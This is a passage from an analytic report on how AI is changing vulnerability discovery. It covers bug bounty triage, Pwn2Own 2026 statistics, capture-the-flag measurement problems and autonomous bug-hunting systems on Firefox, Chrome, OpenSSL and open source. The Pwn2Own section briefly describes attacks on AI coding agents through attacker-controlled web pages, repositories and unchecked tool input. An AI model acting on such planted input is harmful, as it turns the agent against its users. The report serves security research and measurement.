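Similar reasons turn up in bug bounties. Zheng and colleagues studied disclosed HackerOne reports and listed reasons for rejecting claims that a system leaks information, though they don't say how common each reason is. Some reports are false or impossible to reproduce, but others describe something true that the programme doesn't consider a security problem. For example, a website may reveal a harmless version number or file path, or contain passwords that exist only for testing. The fault may also lie with another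 company's software, or the possible harm may be too small to act on.

A model given only the report often misses these cases. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge HackerOne reports, it accepted 91% of the valid ones but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones, so a bug hunter relying on it for a final check would still have sent most of the bad reports. When the researchers also gave it similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, it rejected 86% of the invalid reports about leaked information, up from 29%. A list of the systems in scope raised that share only to 33% and made the model reject more valid reports too. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and newer ones may need less help, but no model can apply a programme's unwritten standards without some record of its decisions.

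### Why 8% and "every report" can both be right

The study's 8.3% and Stenberg's claim that AI was involved in every recent vulnerability report to curl concern different kinds of report. People who look for vulnerabilities in a famous program have much more use for AI than people who report ordinary bugs, most of whom found the bug by accident and may see no need for AI. Projects also tend to take vulnerability reports privately, so a study of public issues would miss them. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it on Stenberg's blog, curl moved its less serious vulnerability reports to public GitHub issues on 26 October 2026, after the study period had ended.

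The methods also differ, because the study counts AI use only when someone mentions or suspects it, while Stenberg judges by how a report reads. The study therefore misses people who used AI without saying so or raising suspicion. Stenberg may flag people who used AI only to tidy up their English, and he could mistake a wordy human for a model.

Many people don't disclose that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as AI slop, and found that only 14% of the submitters had disclosed using AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that only 48.8% of open-source projects' AI policies require disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared 19 scientific software projects and found disclosures on 4.56% of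 proposed changes in the median mainstream project and 0.43% in the median quantum-computing project. All eight mainstream projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects did.

If only 14% of bug reporters who used AI disclosed it, the study's 8.3% would correspond to a true figure of about 59%. That is probably too high, because people who send slop have more reason than most reporters to hide their AI use. But if it were right, more than half of the "other" reports would also have involved AI. The comparison would then be largely between people who disclosed AI use and people who didn't, and it could hide a real effect of AI in either direction.

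Including reports that maintainers suspected of involving AI adds another bias, because maintainers are more likely to suspect AI when a report is bad. This group has only 96 reports, too few to change the overall result much. Hidden AI use has less effect on the odds ratios for particular uses of AI, because they mainly compare AI-involved reports with one another.

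## What do hacking competitions show?

Pwn2Own contestants, who demonstrate their exploits in front of judges, showed more zero-days in 2026 than in 2025. They showed 47 in Berlin in May, up from 28 the year before, and 98 in Ireland in October, up from 73. However, attacks on AI products accounted for the entire increase in Berlin, and the organiser changed much of the target list for Ireland between the two years.

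### More zero-days, lower average prizes

| Contest | Prize money | Zero-days | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 2025 | $1,078,750 | 28 | $38,527 |
| Berlin 2026 | $1,298,250 | 47 | $27,622 |
| Ireland 2024 | $1,066,625 | Over 70 | About $15,000 |
| Ireland 2025 | $1,024,750 | 73 | $14,038 |
| Ireland 2026 | $1,262,000 | 98 | $12,878 |

The Zero Day Initiative, which organised Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 and bought the bugs, counted 28 zero-days. Its Dustin Childs gave that figure in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and repeated it in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026). Some coverage, including Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3M Paid* (2026), gives 29. The totals for Ireland come from Childs's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2024 Day Four and Master of Pwn* (2024) and *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025), and from Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m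 at Pwn2Own* (2026).

The average prize per zero-day fell by 28% in Berlin and 8% in Ireland. The organiser sets the prizes in advance, so they don't measure what it cost to find a zero-day. Only the first winner against a target gets the full amount, so the average drops when more people break the same product. Five entries beat Windows 11 in Berlin in 2026, and they earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500. The prize scale can also change. A fourth-round win against Windows 11 paid $15,000 in 2025 and $7,500 in 2026.

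Collisions, which are attacks that rely on an already known flaw, also distort the average because the organiser usually pays something for them. In Berlin, four entries broke into Anthropic's Claude products on stage and earned $70,000 in total, but none counted as zero-days because other people had already found the flaws.

The zero-day count can also mislead, because one attack can use several flaws. *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) lists two Irish entries from the team VinSOC. One used seven zero-days against a Philips smart-lighting hub, and the other used five against an Oracle database. Those two supplied 12 of the day's 32 zero-days, although Childs had scheduled 21 entries. Contestants can also know of more flaws than they show. Teams that attacked Megatron Bridge, an NVIDIA tool for converting AI models between formats, said they had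 found many ways in when they needed only one.

Much of the growth in zero-days at the Ireland contest came from more entries. The 2025 contest had 53 attempts, according to Childs's daily numbers, and the 2026 contest had "more than 60" entries. If there were 65, entries rose by 23% and zero-days per entry by 9%.

Interest in the contest was also growing before February, when the models that the bounty platforms blame for their surge came out. The car-hacking edition in Tokyo in January 2026 attracted a record 73 entries, according to thenote.app's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026).

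### Attacks on AI products and attacks made with AI

Headlines about "AI hacking" at Pwn2Own mix up attacks on AI products, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with attacks made using AI. Most of the available numbers are about attacks on AI products, because the organiser publishes detailed results about the targets but very little about the tools used to attack them.

Pwn2Own first included an AI category in Berlin in 2025. For 2026, the organiser split it into four: databases used by AI systems, coding agents, programs for running models on one's own computer, and NVIDIA products. The daily results that Childs published make it possible to sort the 47 zero-days by target:

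| Zero-days in Berlin | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In AI products | 7 | 26 |
| In everything else | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 28 | 47 |

Contestants found the same number of zero-days in browsers, operating systems, servers and other conventional products as a year earlier. Much of the fall in the average prize came from lower awards for AI products, which averaged about $19,000 per zero-day in 2026, compared with about $38,000 for other products.

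AI products were probably easier targets because many are new and they connect to a lot of other software. TrendAI, the Trend Micro brand that now runs the Zero Day Initiative, says in its report on the Berlin contest that every AI product that was hacked had trusted input from an external tool or protocol without checking it. For coding agents, the rules required the attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, during a common use of the agent. Getting a model to produce forbidden output didn't count unless it crossed a security boundary.

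The 26 zero-days are good evidence that AI products are insecure, but weak evidence that AI has made people better at finding flaws. A capable researcher might have found many flaws in such new software without AI.

The unchanged count of 21 is not strong evidence in the other direction either. AI products took up 27 of the 49 entries, so conventional products may have had fewer slots than in 2025. Software makers can also use AI to fix flaws before a contest, which would leave fewer to demonstrate even if contestants had improved.

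Firefox may be an example. The organiser raised the prize for a "renderer-only" attack, which takes over the part of the browser that displays web pages, from $50,000 to $75,000. Manfred Paul had won the smaller prize in 2025. None of the three entries for the larger prize succeeded in 2026, as two teams withdrew and another ran out of time. That same week, Mozilla had fixed a set of Firefox flaws reported by a researcher who had failed to get a place in the contest. According to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs confirmed that the fix eliminated other Firefox entries.

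### Collisions and failures

The results in Berlin also differed by type of target:

| Result in Berlin, 2026 | AI products | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Success with new flaws only | 14 | 12 |
| Success with a mix of new and known flaws | 2 | 1 |
| Success with known flaws only | 7 | 0 |
| Failure | 3 | 5 |
| Withdrawal | 1 | 4 |
| Total entries | 27 | 22 |

Nine of the 23 successful attacks on AI products relied at least partly on a known flaw, compared with one of the 13 successful attacks on other products. Coding agents were a popular target that year, so some contestants were likely to use flaws that others had already found.

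Security Point Break reads the Claude collisions as a sign that Anthropic finds its own bugs first and that outside researchers are converging on the same ones. The organiser's notes partly support both readings. Anthropic already knew about the flaw in one Claude Code entry, but TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that two others collided with bugs found earlier in the same competition. Those later contestants were unlucky in the draw, because with a different running order one of them would have supplied the new zero-day and someone else would have had the collision.

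Failed attempts are hard to interpret because an exploit that usually works in practice runs can still fail during the contest. In Berlin, one person tried to break Oracle's AI database and failed. Five months later in Ireland, at least two teams succeeded. Tools or skills may have improved, or more people may simply have tried.

### The entries that never reached the stage

Pwn2Own Berlin had more entries than slots, for the first time in the contest's 19 years. The organiser received close to 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration and turned away people with working attacks. Childs told Security Point Break that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative had risen 450% in a year. He called the extra contest entries "the direct result" of researchers using AI to find bugs and to write the documents they need to register.

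That is the clearest claim from an organiser that AI increased the number of findings, and Childs is well placed to make it because his team reads the submissions. But discovery is only one of the two effects of AI he named. If writing up an attack now takes an afternoon instead of a week, people will enter attacks they previously wouldn't have submitted. The new AI categories also gave entrants more places to look for bugs.

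The total of 47 is therefore a poor guide to how many zero-days contestants could have shown. One group, xchglabs, reportedly prepared 86 vulnerabilities in AI and related software, nearly twice the contest total, and the organiser rejected all of them. An unverified community count put the number of rejected researchers above 150. The judges tested none of the rejected attacks, so nobody knows how many were real or new. Many would presumably have collided, as accepted entries against AI products often did.

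Childs also said that agentic AI now filters the incoming cases, so that "an analyst is looking at 20 cases instead of 1,000". If the figures are literal, the filter removes 98% of submissions, most of which must be junk or repeats. He may have meant them only as an illustration, but they make it hard to believe that most of the 450% increase is good work. He did insist that the increase included elite attacks the contest had no room for.

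Selection also affects the success rate. TrendAI says it had to be selective about whom to admit to Berlin, and it presumably favoured people who had succeeded before. For Ireland, it required past earnings for all but ten places. The Irish results can't show whether AI has turned beginners into successful contestants, because the rules kept most beginners out.

The organiser changed the Irish targets at the same time. Childs wrote that it had dropped most of the consumer devices and cut the number of printers, while adding health gadgets, AI infrastructure and coding agents. At least eight of the first day's 32 zero-days were in AI products, a category the Irish contest did not have in 2025. Those eight alone amount to about a third of the increase over the previous year. But the dropped consumer devices would probably have added to the total.

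### Phones, servers and the established teams

A fairer comparison would use targets that appeared in both years and that manufacturers work hard to protect. Samsung's Galaxy phone is the best candidate. According to Childs, a single successful attack on it was the highlight of the second day in 2025, and another team was due to try the next day. In 2026, contestants broke into the new model, which was running current software, six times in the first two days and once more on the last, according to Antipov (2026), in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*.

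That looks like a real increase in successful attacks on a well-defended product. It doesn't mean the teams found seven times as many vulnerabilities, because some of the attacks overlapped. The last one combined a new flaw with a known one and earned $8,250, compared with the $50,000 on offer for the first success. The contest also had a record number of phone entries, and nobody has published how long the teams spent or what tools they used.

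Contestants exploited Google's Pixel 10 three times on the final day, winning $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500. These prizes, the subject of Kovacs (2026), *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, made up 45% of the prize money. Without them, the contest would have paid about $700,000, roughly a third less than in 2025, though the number of zero-days would still have been large. So the number of findings and the prize total rose for mostly different reasons.

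The very hardest targets drew no entries at all. Apple's iPhone 17 carried a prize of up to $300,000 in Ireland, and no team registered for it. In Berlin, no accepted entry targeted Hyper-V, which had the largest prize, or Microsoft Office. If AI had made attacks of this kind routine, somebody would probably have tried to collect. (A researcher with a working iPhone exploit might get a better price from a private buyer, so an empty slot does not prove that nobody has one.)

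Established experts still took most of the big prizes. The Taiwanese team DEVCORE won in Berlin, where all four of its entries succeeded and earned $505,000, or 39% of the total prize money. Those entries used 10 of the 21 zero-days in conventional products. One man, Orange Tsai, used seven of the ten in two attacks, on Microsoft's Edge browser and Exchange mail server. STAR Labs, the 2025 winner, came second.

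All four flaws in the Edge attack were logic errors, meaning the code ran as written but the programmers' reasoning was wrong. TrendAI found this surprising in a browser, where people expect memory-handling mistakes. AI tools have found similar errors in curl, but we can't tell from Tsai's success whether AI helped in this attack.

Ikotas Labs, the Japanese team that won in Ireland in October, earned $361,000 there, up from $48,000 in Berlin in May. Its targets in Ireland included the Pixel, Codex, the Oracle database and the Galaxy. A small company that can attack such different products within a few months may well be getting help from AI. It may also just have good people, and a single $300,000 prize for a Pixel attack accounts for most of the increase in its winnings.

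### What contestants said about their own use of AI

TrendAI's staff spoke to teams in Berlin and reported that most had used AI agents to choose where to attack, find vulnerabilities and build exploits, and that only a small number had worked entirely without AI. In a separate article on AI at the contest, TrendAI makes the stronger claim that every team used a language model somewhere in its work.

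The accounts differ partly because "use" can refer to several different tasks. Nearly everyone had a model help with the white paper that must accompany each exploit, and teams who don't speak English found it useful for translation. Many teams also used coding agents to search for flaws. All of these teams reported many false alarms, which TrendAI considers normal because conventional bug hunting also has many dead ends. Other teams used AI mainly to develop the exploit after they had found the flaw.

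TrendAI published no counts for any of these uses. The second article's writer attended only disclosures for some of the AI products, so the article is least informative about the attacks that won the most money, such as those on Exchange and VMware's ESXi. TrendAI also sells protection against the threats it describes, so it has a reason to emphasise how fast attackers are moving.

None of the contestants the author met said they had used Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, or belonged to a special access programme for security researchers. If no contestant had such access, ordinary commercial models were enough for whatever AI contributed in Berlin.

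In the author's own experiments, coding agents mostly searched files for text, ran short scripts and looked things up online, and did none of the sophisticated analysis the author had expected. But they worked much faster than a person and could read programming languages the author knew only slightly. These results suggest that AI contributed speed, which Pwn2Own doesn't measure, rather than accuracy.

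Winners have said less about their methods. Before the Berlin contest, Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs wrote on X that AI was causing a "mass discovery" of zero-days and overwhelming the organisers, but he did not say in the post how his own team worked.

### Why puzzles tell a different story

Capture-the-flag players report a much sharper change than the Pwn2Own results show, but the AI successes described earlier only weakly support their reports. The AI system's win at Florida State was so narrow that one more puzzle might have reversed it. The system that quickly solved the beginners' puzzles did so after the contest, when players may already have posted solutions.

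Even a sweeping victory would be hard to convert into a claim about real software, mainly because flaws are much rarer there than in competition puzzles. For example, suppose a system examines a program piece by piece, recognising 90% of flawed pieces and wrongly flagging 1% of sound ones. In a puzzle with ten pieces, one of them flawed, about nine in ten of its alarms would be right. In a real program with 10,000 pieces, five of them flawed, it would find four or five flaws and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would then be correct, even though its accuracy on each piece hadn't changed.

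In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, nobody would have had to read the 40 mistaken vulnerability claims in curl's November batch. Players know at once whether an attack has worked because a successful one gives them the flag, so an agent can try a hundred wrong ideas and submit only the one that succeeds. Real bug hunting has no such signal for most flaws.

Puzzles can also make an AI system look less capable than it would be in practice. The organisers choose which flaw to hide and often add obstacles to make the puzzle fun or frustrating. A bug hunter can give up on a difficult piece of code and try another, and needs to find only the flaws within reach. A CTF player must also complete the attack to get the flag, while many bounty programmes accept a convincing demonstration that stops well short of a full attack.

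Scores also have a ceiling. When several teams solve every puzzle, the scoreboard can rank them only by speed. Many contests also reduce the points for a puzzle as more teams solve it, so if AI lets every team solve the easy puzzles, nearly all the difference in scores comes from the few hard ones. If more teams solved every puzzle than in the previous year, that would suggest players had improved, as long as the puzzles were equally difficult. But organisers who know that players have AI will try to write harder puzzles, so solve rates could stay level or fall even as players and their tools got much better.

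Ranks have a similar weakness. An AI team could fall from the top tenth one year to the top quarter the next without getting worse, if its human opponents had started using the same models.

### What separate divisions would show

A contest could avoid some of these problems with declared divisions for people without AI, people with AI, and perhaps AI systems alone. Everyone would get the same tasks and time. Comparing scores in the first two divisions would then give an estimate of how much AI adds to a person's score, which neither Pwn2Own nor an ordinary CTF can provide.

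How people ended up in each division would matter a great deal. Suppose 200 players enter. Without AI, half would solve 12 puzzles each and the weaker half would solve 6. AI adds two puzzles for anyone who uses it. If the organiser assigns players at random, the AI division will average 11 puzzles and the other division 9, correctly showing a gain of two. If players choose for themselves and 80 of the strong players but only 20 of the weaker ones pick the AI division, the averages will be 12.8 and 7.2. AI would then appear to add 5.6 puzzles, nearly three times its real effect.

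A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. Players at an online event can use a model on a second computer, and a division that forbids AI gives them a strong reason to hide it. Undeclared use would raise the scores in the no-AI division and make AI look less helpful than it is. Supervised rooms would solve this, but the group of players would be smaller and less representative.

Such a contest would still only measure puzzle-solving. To measure vulnerability discovery, the organisers would need to give both divisions real software with no known flaws and equal time and budgets, and have independent experts judge the findings. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge fixed the budget and used real projects, but it had no human division for comparison.

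Pwn2Own alone is too small to show whether AI helps entries succeed. If 18 of 24 entries that used AI succeeded, compared with 14 of 24 entries without it, the difference could easily be due to luck. The no-AI division might also be nearly empty, if TrendAI is right about how few teams still work that way. Every contestant already has to write a white paper, so an easier improvement would be to have them report in it how many hours the search took, how much the team spent on AI, how many leads it abandoned, and whether a person or a model first found the flaw. The answers would rely on the contestants' honesty, but they would cover the months of private work before the stage attempt.

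## What do AI systems find when they search largely on their own?

When a Pwn2Own team breaks into a phone, outsiders can't tell how much of the work its tools did. Systems that search for flaws with little human direction are better evidence of what the tools can do. Even with these systems, people choose the software to search, build the programs around the model and usually check the results. "Autonomous" normally means only that nobody steers the search once it has started.

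### The first autonomous bug hunters

In June 2025, a system built by the startup XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* explains that researchers earn reputation points for both the number and the complexity of their findings, so many small flaws can outweigh a few serious ones. HackerOne also gives an impact score from 1 to 50 for severity. XBOW scored around 17 because it mostly found flaws of low to medium severity. HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals in its rankings.

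*The Road to Top 1* states that XBOW's system produced nearly 1,060 reports. Programmes had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, mostly without going on to fix them. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and the rest were mostly still open. Of the 886 reports with a decision, 433 (49%) were therefore valid, or 72% if duplicates count as valid. These figures contradict the post's claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

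XBOW also gives severity ratings for 885 reports from a 90-day period, a third of them high or critical. But the accepted, duplicate and open reports add up to only 799, so programmes must have turned down dozens of the rated reports.

XBOW's staff did a good deal of the work before and after the search. They helped interpret the programmes' rules, built a scoring system for choosing targets, and reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne required. The system also had automatic checks for each type of flaw, many of them ordinary programs. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, warning people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the system cost more to run than it earned in bounties.

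By October 2025, HackerOne had counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents. *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) gives their success rate as 49%, about twice the share of reports that HackerOne later said were valid across the whole platform. HackerOne said the agents could find surface-level flaws, such as pages that let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, but that finding deeper flaws still required human creativity. XBOW's 433 valid reports probably make up most of the 560, so the two counts are not independent evidence. Agents supplied less than 1% of the platform's valid reports that year.

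Nobody knows how many flaws XBOW overlooked. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, misses can be counted for the flaws that were planted, and the finalists' systems together missed nine of 63. They might do worse on natural flaws, since a flaw added on purpose can stand out from the code around it, and curl's founder thought some of the planted ones were crude.

### Firefox

Claude Opus 4.6's search of Firefox in early 2026 led to 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, three of its researchers confirmed the first finding before they reported it. By then Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even if nobody was sure a crash mattered for security. The acceptance rate of about 20% is therefore for largely unfiltered output and isn't comparable with XBOW's 49%, which came after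 a staff review.

Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the search, but it says finding a vulnerability was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting one. It spent about $4,000 to get two working exploits, or $2,000 each. If it meant the cost per working exploit, each vulnerability cost about $200 and all 22 cost about $4,400, slightly below the range that Pesoli and colleagues assumed.

Mozilla then built its own system on its existing fuzzing equipment. Its engineers had tried older models, including GPT-4, but these raised too many false alarms. As Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains, the new system has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which filters out claims it can't reproduce. The engineers started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to Mythos Preview.

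Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its April releases fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. By Mozilla's rough breakdown, its AI system found about 345 of the 423, outside researchers reported 41, and fuzzing and other internal methods found the remaining 37 or so. Even without the AI system's finds, the total would be about three times the usual monthly figure, though some of the outside researchers presumably used AI too.

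Mozilla has less reason than an AI company to inflate these numbers, since it has to fix whatever it counts. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla opened twelve of the bug reports to the public earlier than usual. But it didn't say how many candidates there were or how much the search cost. Mozilla rates certain memory errors "high" on the assumption that a determined attacker could exploit them, even if nobody has built a working attack. In most cases, an attacker would need to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's other defences.

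Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Much of that difference may come from how the searches were run rather than from the model. Outsiders spent two weeks on the February search, while in April Mozilla's engineers chose where to look and used a system they had been improving for weeks. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also says that its system had already found an impressive number of flaws with Opus 4.6.

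Mozilla said it had seen no flaws from Mythos that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The gain was in how many flaws Mythos found in a short time.

Mozilla grouped the 316 bugs that it had found internally and fixed in Firefox 150 under just three CVEs, so a CVE count would have missed nearly all of them. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw that it finds itself, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). The same bugs could therefore add hundreds of CVEs today.

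The newest result comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 and has so far opened only to selected partners. OpenAI reports that it found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them as high severity and that OpenAI's researchers prepared the evidence and repeatable tests. Coverage of the launch doesn't give the number of false alarms or the cost. Mozilla had been using AI to search Firefox since the spring, so either those searches had missed serious flaws or newer code had introduced them.

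*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) also reports 948 Linux exploits, which the model built after reproducing 1,724 flaws that were presumably already on record. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built 166 with the same research set-up, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). This is a rare comparison in which only the model seems to have changed, but it measures skill at exploiting flaws, not at finding them.

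### Chrome and Big Sleep

Google's agent Big Sleep had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security* (2025). The next year Google announced twenty more, in FFmpeg, ImageMagick and other open-source programs. A spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* said that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them, but that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without help.

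In early 2026, the Chrome team built another system, this one based on Google's Gemini models. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The average number of fixes per version therefore rose from fewer than 47 to 536.

It is unclear how many of these flaws AI found. Chrome 149 accounted for 429 of the fixes, and Google hadn't linked them to AI when The Hacker News (2026) covered them in June. Google's own staff had found 19 of the 22 critical flaws and all but ten of the roughly 90 high-severity ones. In late July, Google confirmed that AI had driven the year's increase, according to SecurityWeek, but published no breakdown by source.

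The number of fixes also depends on how fast a team can repair bugs. Google now uses AI to draft fixes for most vulnerabilities, so its developers may have cleared some older reports as well as new ones. Reports from outside Google had also surged, and by March 2026 Chrome had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, examine all new changes to Chrome's code every day. In May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. This is one of Google's smaller numbers, but it is easier to attribute to AI. Flaws caught this early never get a CVE, so a company that uses AI well this way may eventually report fewer vulnerabilities.

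### AISLE and OpenSSL

AISLE, the company that found about half of curl's recent vulnerabilities, has a similar record in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL's maintainers decide which findings get a CVE, so AISLE can't inflate the total. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort credits AISLE with three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. Of January's twelve, one was high severity, one moderate and ten low, according to the personal blog HackingPassion.

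OpenSSL's record confirms that the flaws were real, but not that an AI system found them. For one of the January flaws, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and someone from another company. Outsiders have to rely on AISLE's own account of how much its system did alone, as they do with XBOW's and Google's claims. AISLE (2026) names four people who contributed to the April discoveries, but doesn't report how many hours they worked or how many false leads there were.

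AISLE argues that the April release shows the strength of combining several models, because its system found five flaws while Anthropic, with its more powerful model, reported only one. This is weak evidence, because nobody has published how hard Anthropic searched and AISLE had been studying OpenSSL since August 2025. AISLE also says that other researchers reported three of its five flaws at about the same time, so OpenSSL would have learned of those without AISLE.

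### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software with Mythos before similar models become widely available. One part of it is a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported these results:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
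| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical findings reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. Anthropic applied the confirmation rate from these checks to the unchecked findings and estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. That assumes the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate, which may not be true if people chose the most promising ones to check first.

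The 90.6% is much higher than the acceptance rate at curl, where the maintainers accepted one of Mythos's five claims. Some of the gap arises because Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if a reviewing firm confirms that it is real, even if it duplicates another finding or the maintainers decline to fix it. A maintainer also has to decide whether the flaw matters for security, given how people actually use the software.

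Maintainers also give lower severity ratings than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. The outside firms come out somewhere between the two, having kept 69% of the findings they confirmed as real in the top two categories. (All of those had started there, so the comparison is only approximate.)

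Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, also doubts the true-positive rate, because the ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. That argument is weaker, because a withdrawn finding wasn't necessarily wrong. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, learns that the flaw was already known, or edits the details and creates a new entry. Garrity's stronger complaint is that Anthropic claimed 421 patched findings on its dashboard, more than twice the number in the ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated others of its own.

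Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for the delay, since it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Still, outsiders can't check a finding until the project publishes a fix.

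Glasswing's partners, about fifty organisations, have reported over ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Outsiders can check even less of that total. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

### Why results differ so much between programs

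| Search | Reports or candidates | Confirmed | High or critical | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | About 1,060 | 433 | Unclear | The programmes |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 112 | 22 | 14 | Mozilla |
| Mythos on Firefox 150 | Not given | 271 | 180 | Mozilla |
| Mythos on open source, to May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 1,094 | Mostly outside firms |
| AISLE on OpenSSL | Not given | 20 | At least 1 | OpenSSL |
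| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | Not given | 81 | 81 | Mozilla |

Mythos found one vulnerability in curl and 271 in Firefox, although both programs had been through years of testing. One likely reason for the difference is that three AI tools had already searched curl when Mythos scanned it, whereas Firefox had mostly been through fuzzing and human review. Fuzzing is poor at finding some flaws, such as those that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page. Mozilla says AI covers that part of the browser much more thoroughly. Stenberg notes that the report on the curl scan described finding anything in the most heavily used code as unlikely.

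Earlier AI scans sometimes leave many flaws for later ones to find. Big Sleep and Mythos had both found flaws in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, before the startup Depthfirst announced 21 more in June 2026. In August, AISLE reported another 21 issues in FFmpeg, six of them with new CVEs. Mythos's search of FFmpeg cost about $10,000, according to The Next Web, and Depthfirst claims to have done comparable work for a tenth of that. If so, Depthfirst spent under $50 per flaw, not counting the time needed to check and fix them.

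FFmpeg is also about eight times the size of curl, with about 1.5 million lines of code against 178,000. Depthfirst found 21 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, or one for every 71,000 lines, and Mythos found one in curl. After adjusting for size, Depthfirst's rate is about 2.5 times higher, a difference that could easily be chance because Mythos had only one finding.

What an AI finds also depends on how the software is designed. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by one route, so Mozilla changed the design to block it. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the AI had tried that route many times and failed. A thorough search may therefore find few bugs because the software is well designed.

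Earlier scans affect what is left to find, so a fair comparison would run each model on the same version of the code with the same budget and supporting software. The Windows benchmark came close to this. The 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found would be much better evidence of progress since the spring if someone also ran Mythos on the same version of Firefox.

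## Can less experienced researchers now find serious vulnerabilities?

If an AI system can find flaws in Firefox with little direction, a beginner using one might find them too. That idea combines five claims: that newcomers take part more, send more reports, send more valid ones, find serious flaws, and earn money. Platforms have good evidence that participation and submissions have grown, but they have published much less about whether beginners find serious flaws or get paid for them. The best evidence on beginners' ability comes from experiments, mostly on test systems rather than real products.

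### Who sends the additional reports

GitHub wrote in a post about its own bounty that AI and other new tools had "lowered the barrier to entry for security research". It welcomed the newcomers but also reported a sharp increase in submissions that show no real security impact. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports a similar account from Michael Skelton, who heads operations at Bugcrowd. He says that larger groups of people have quickly joined in, using AI without understanding it well, and are sending a growing number of low-effort reports.

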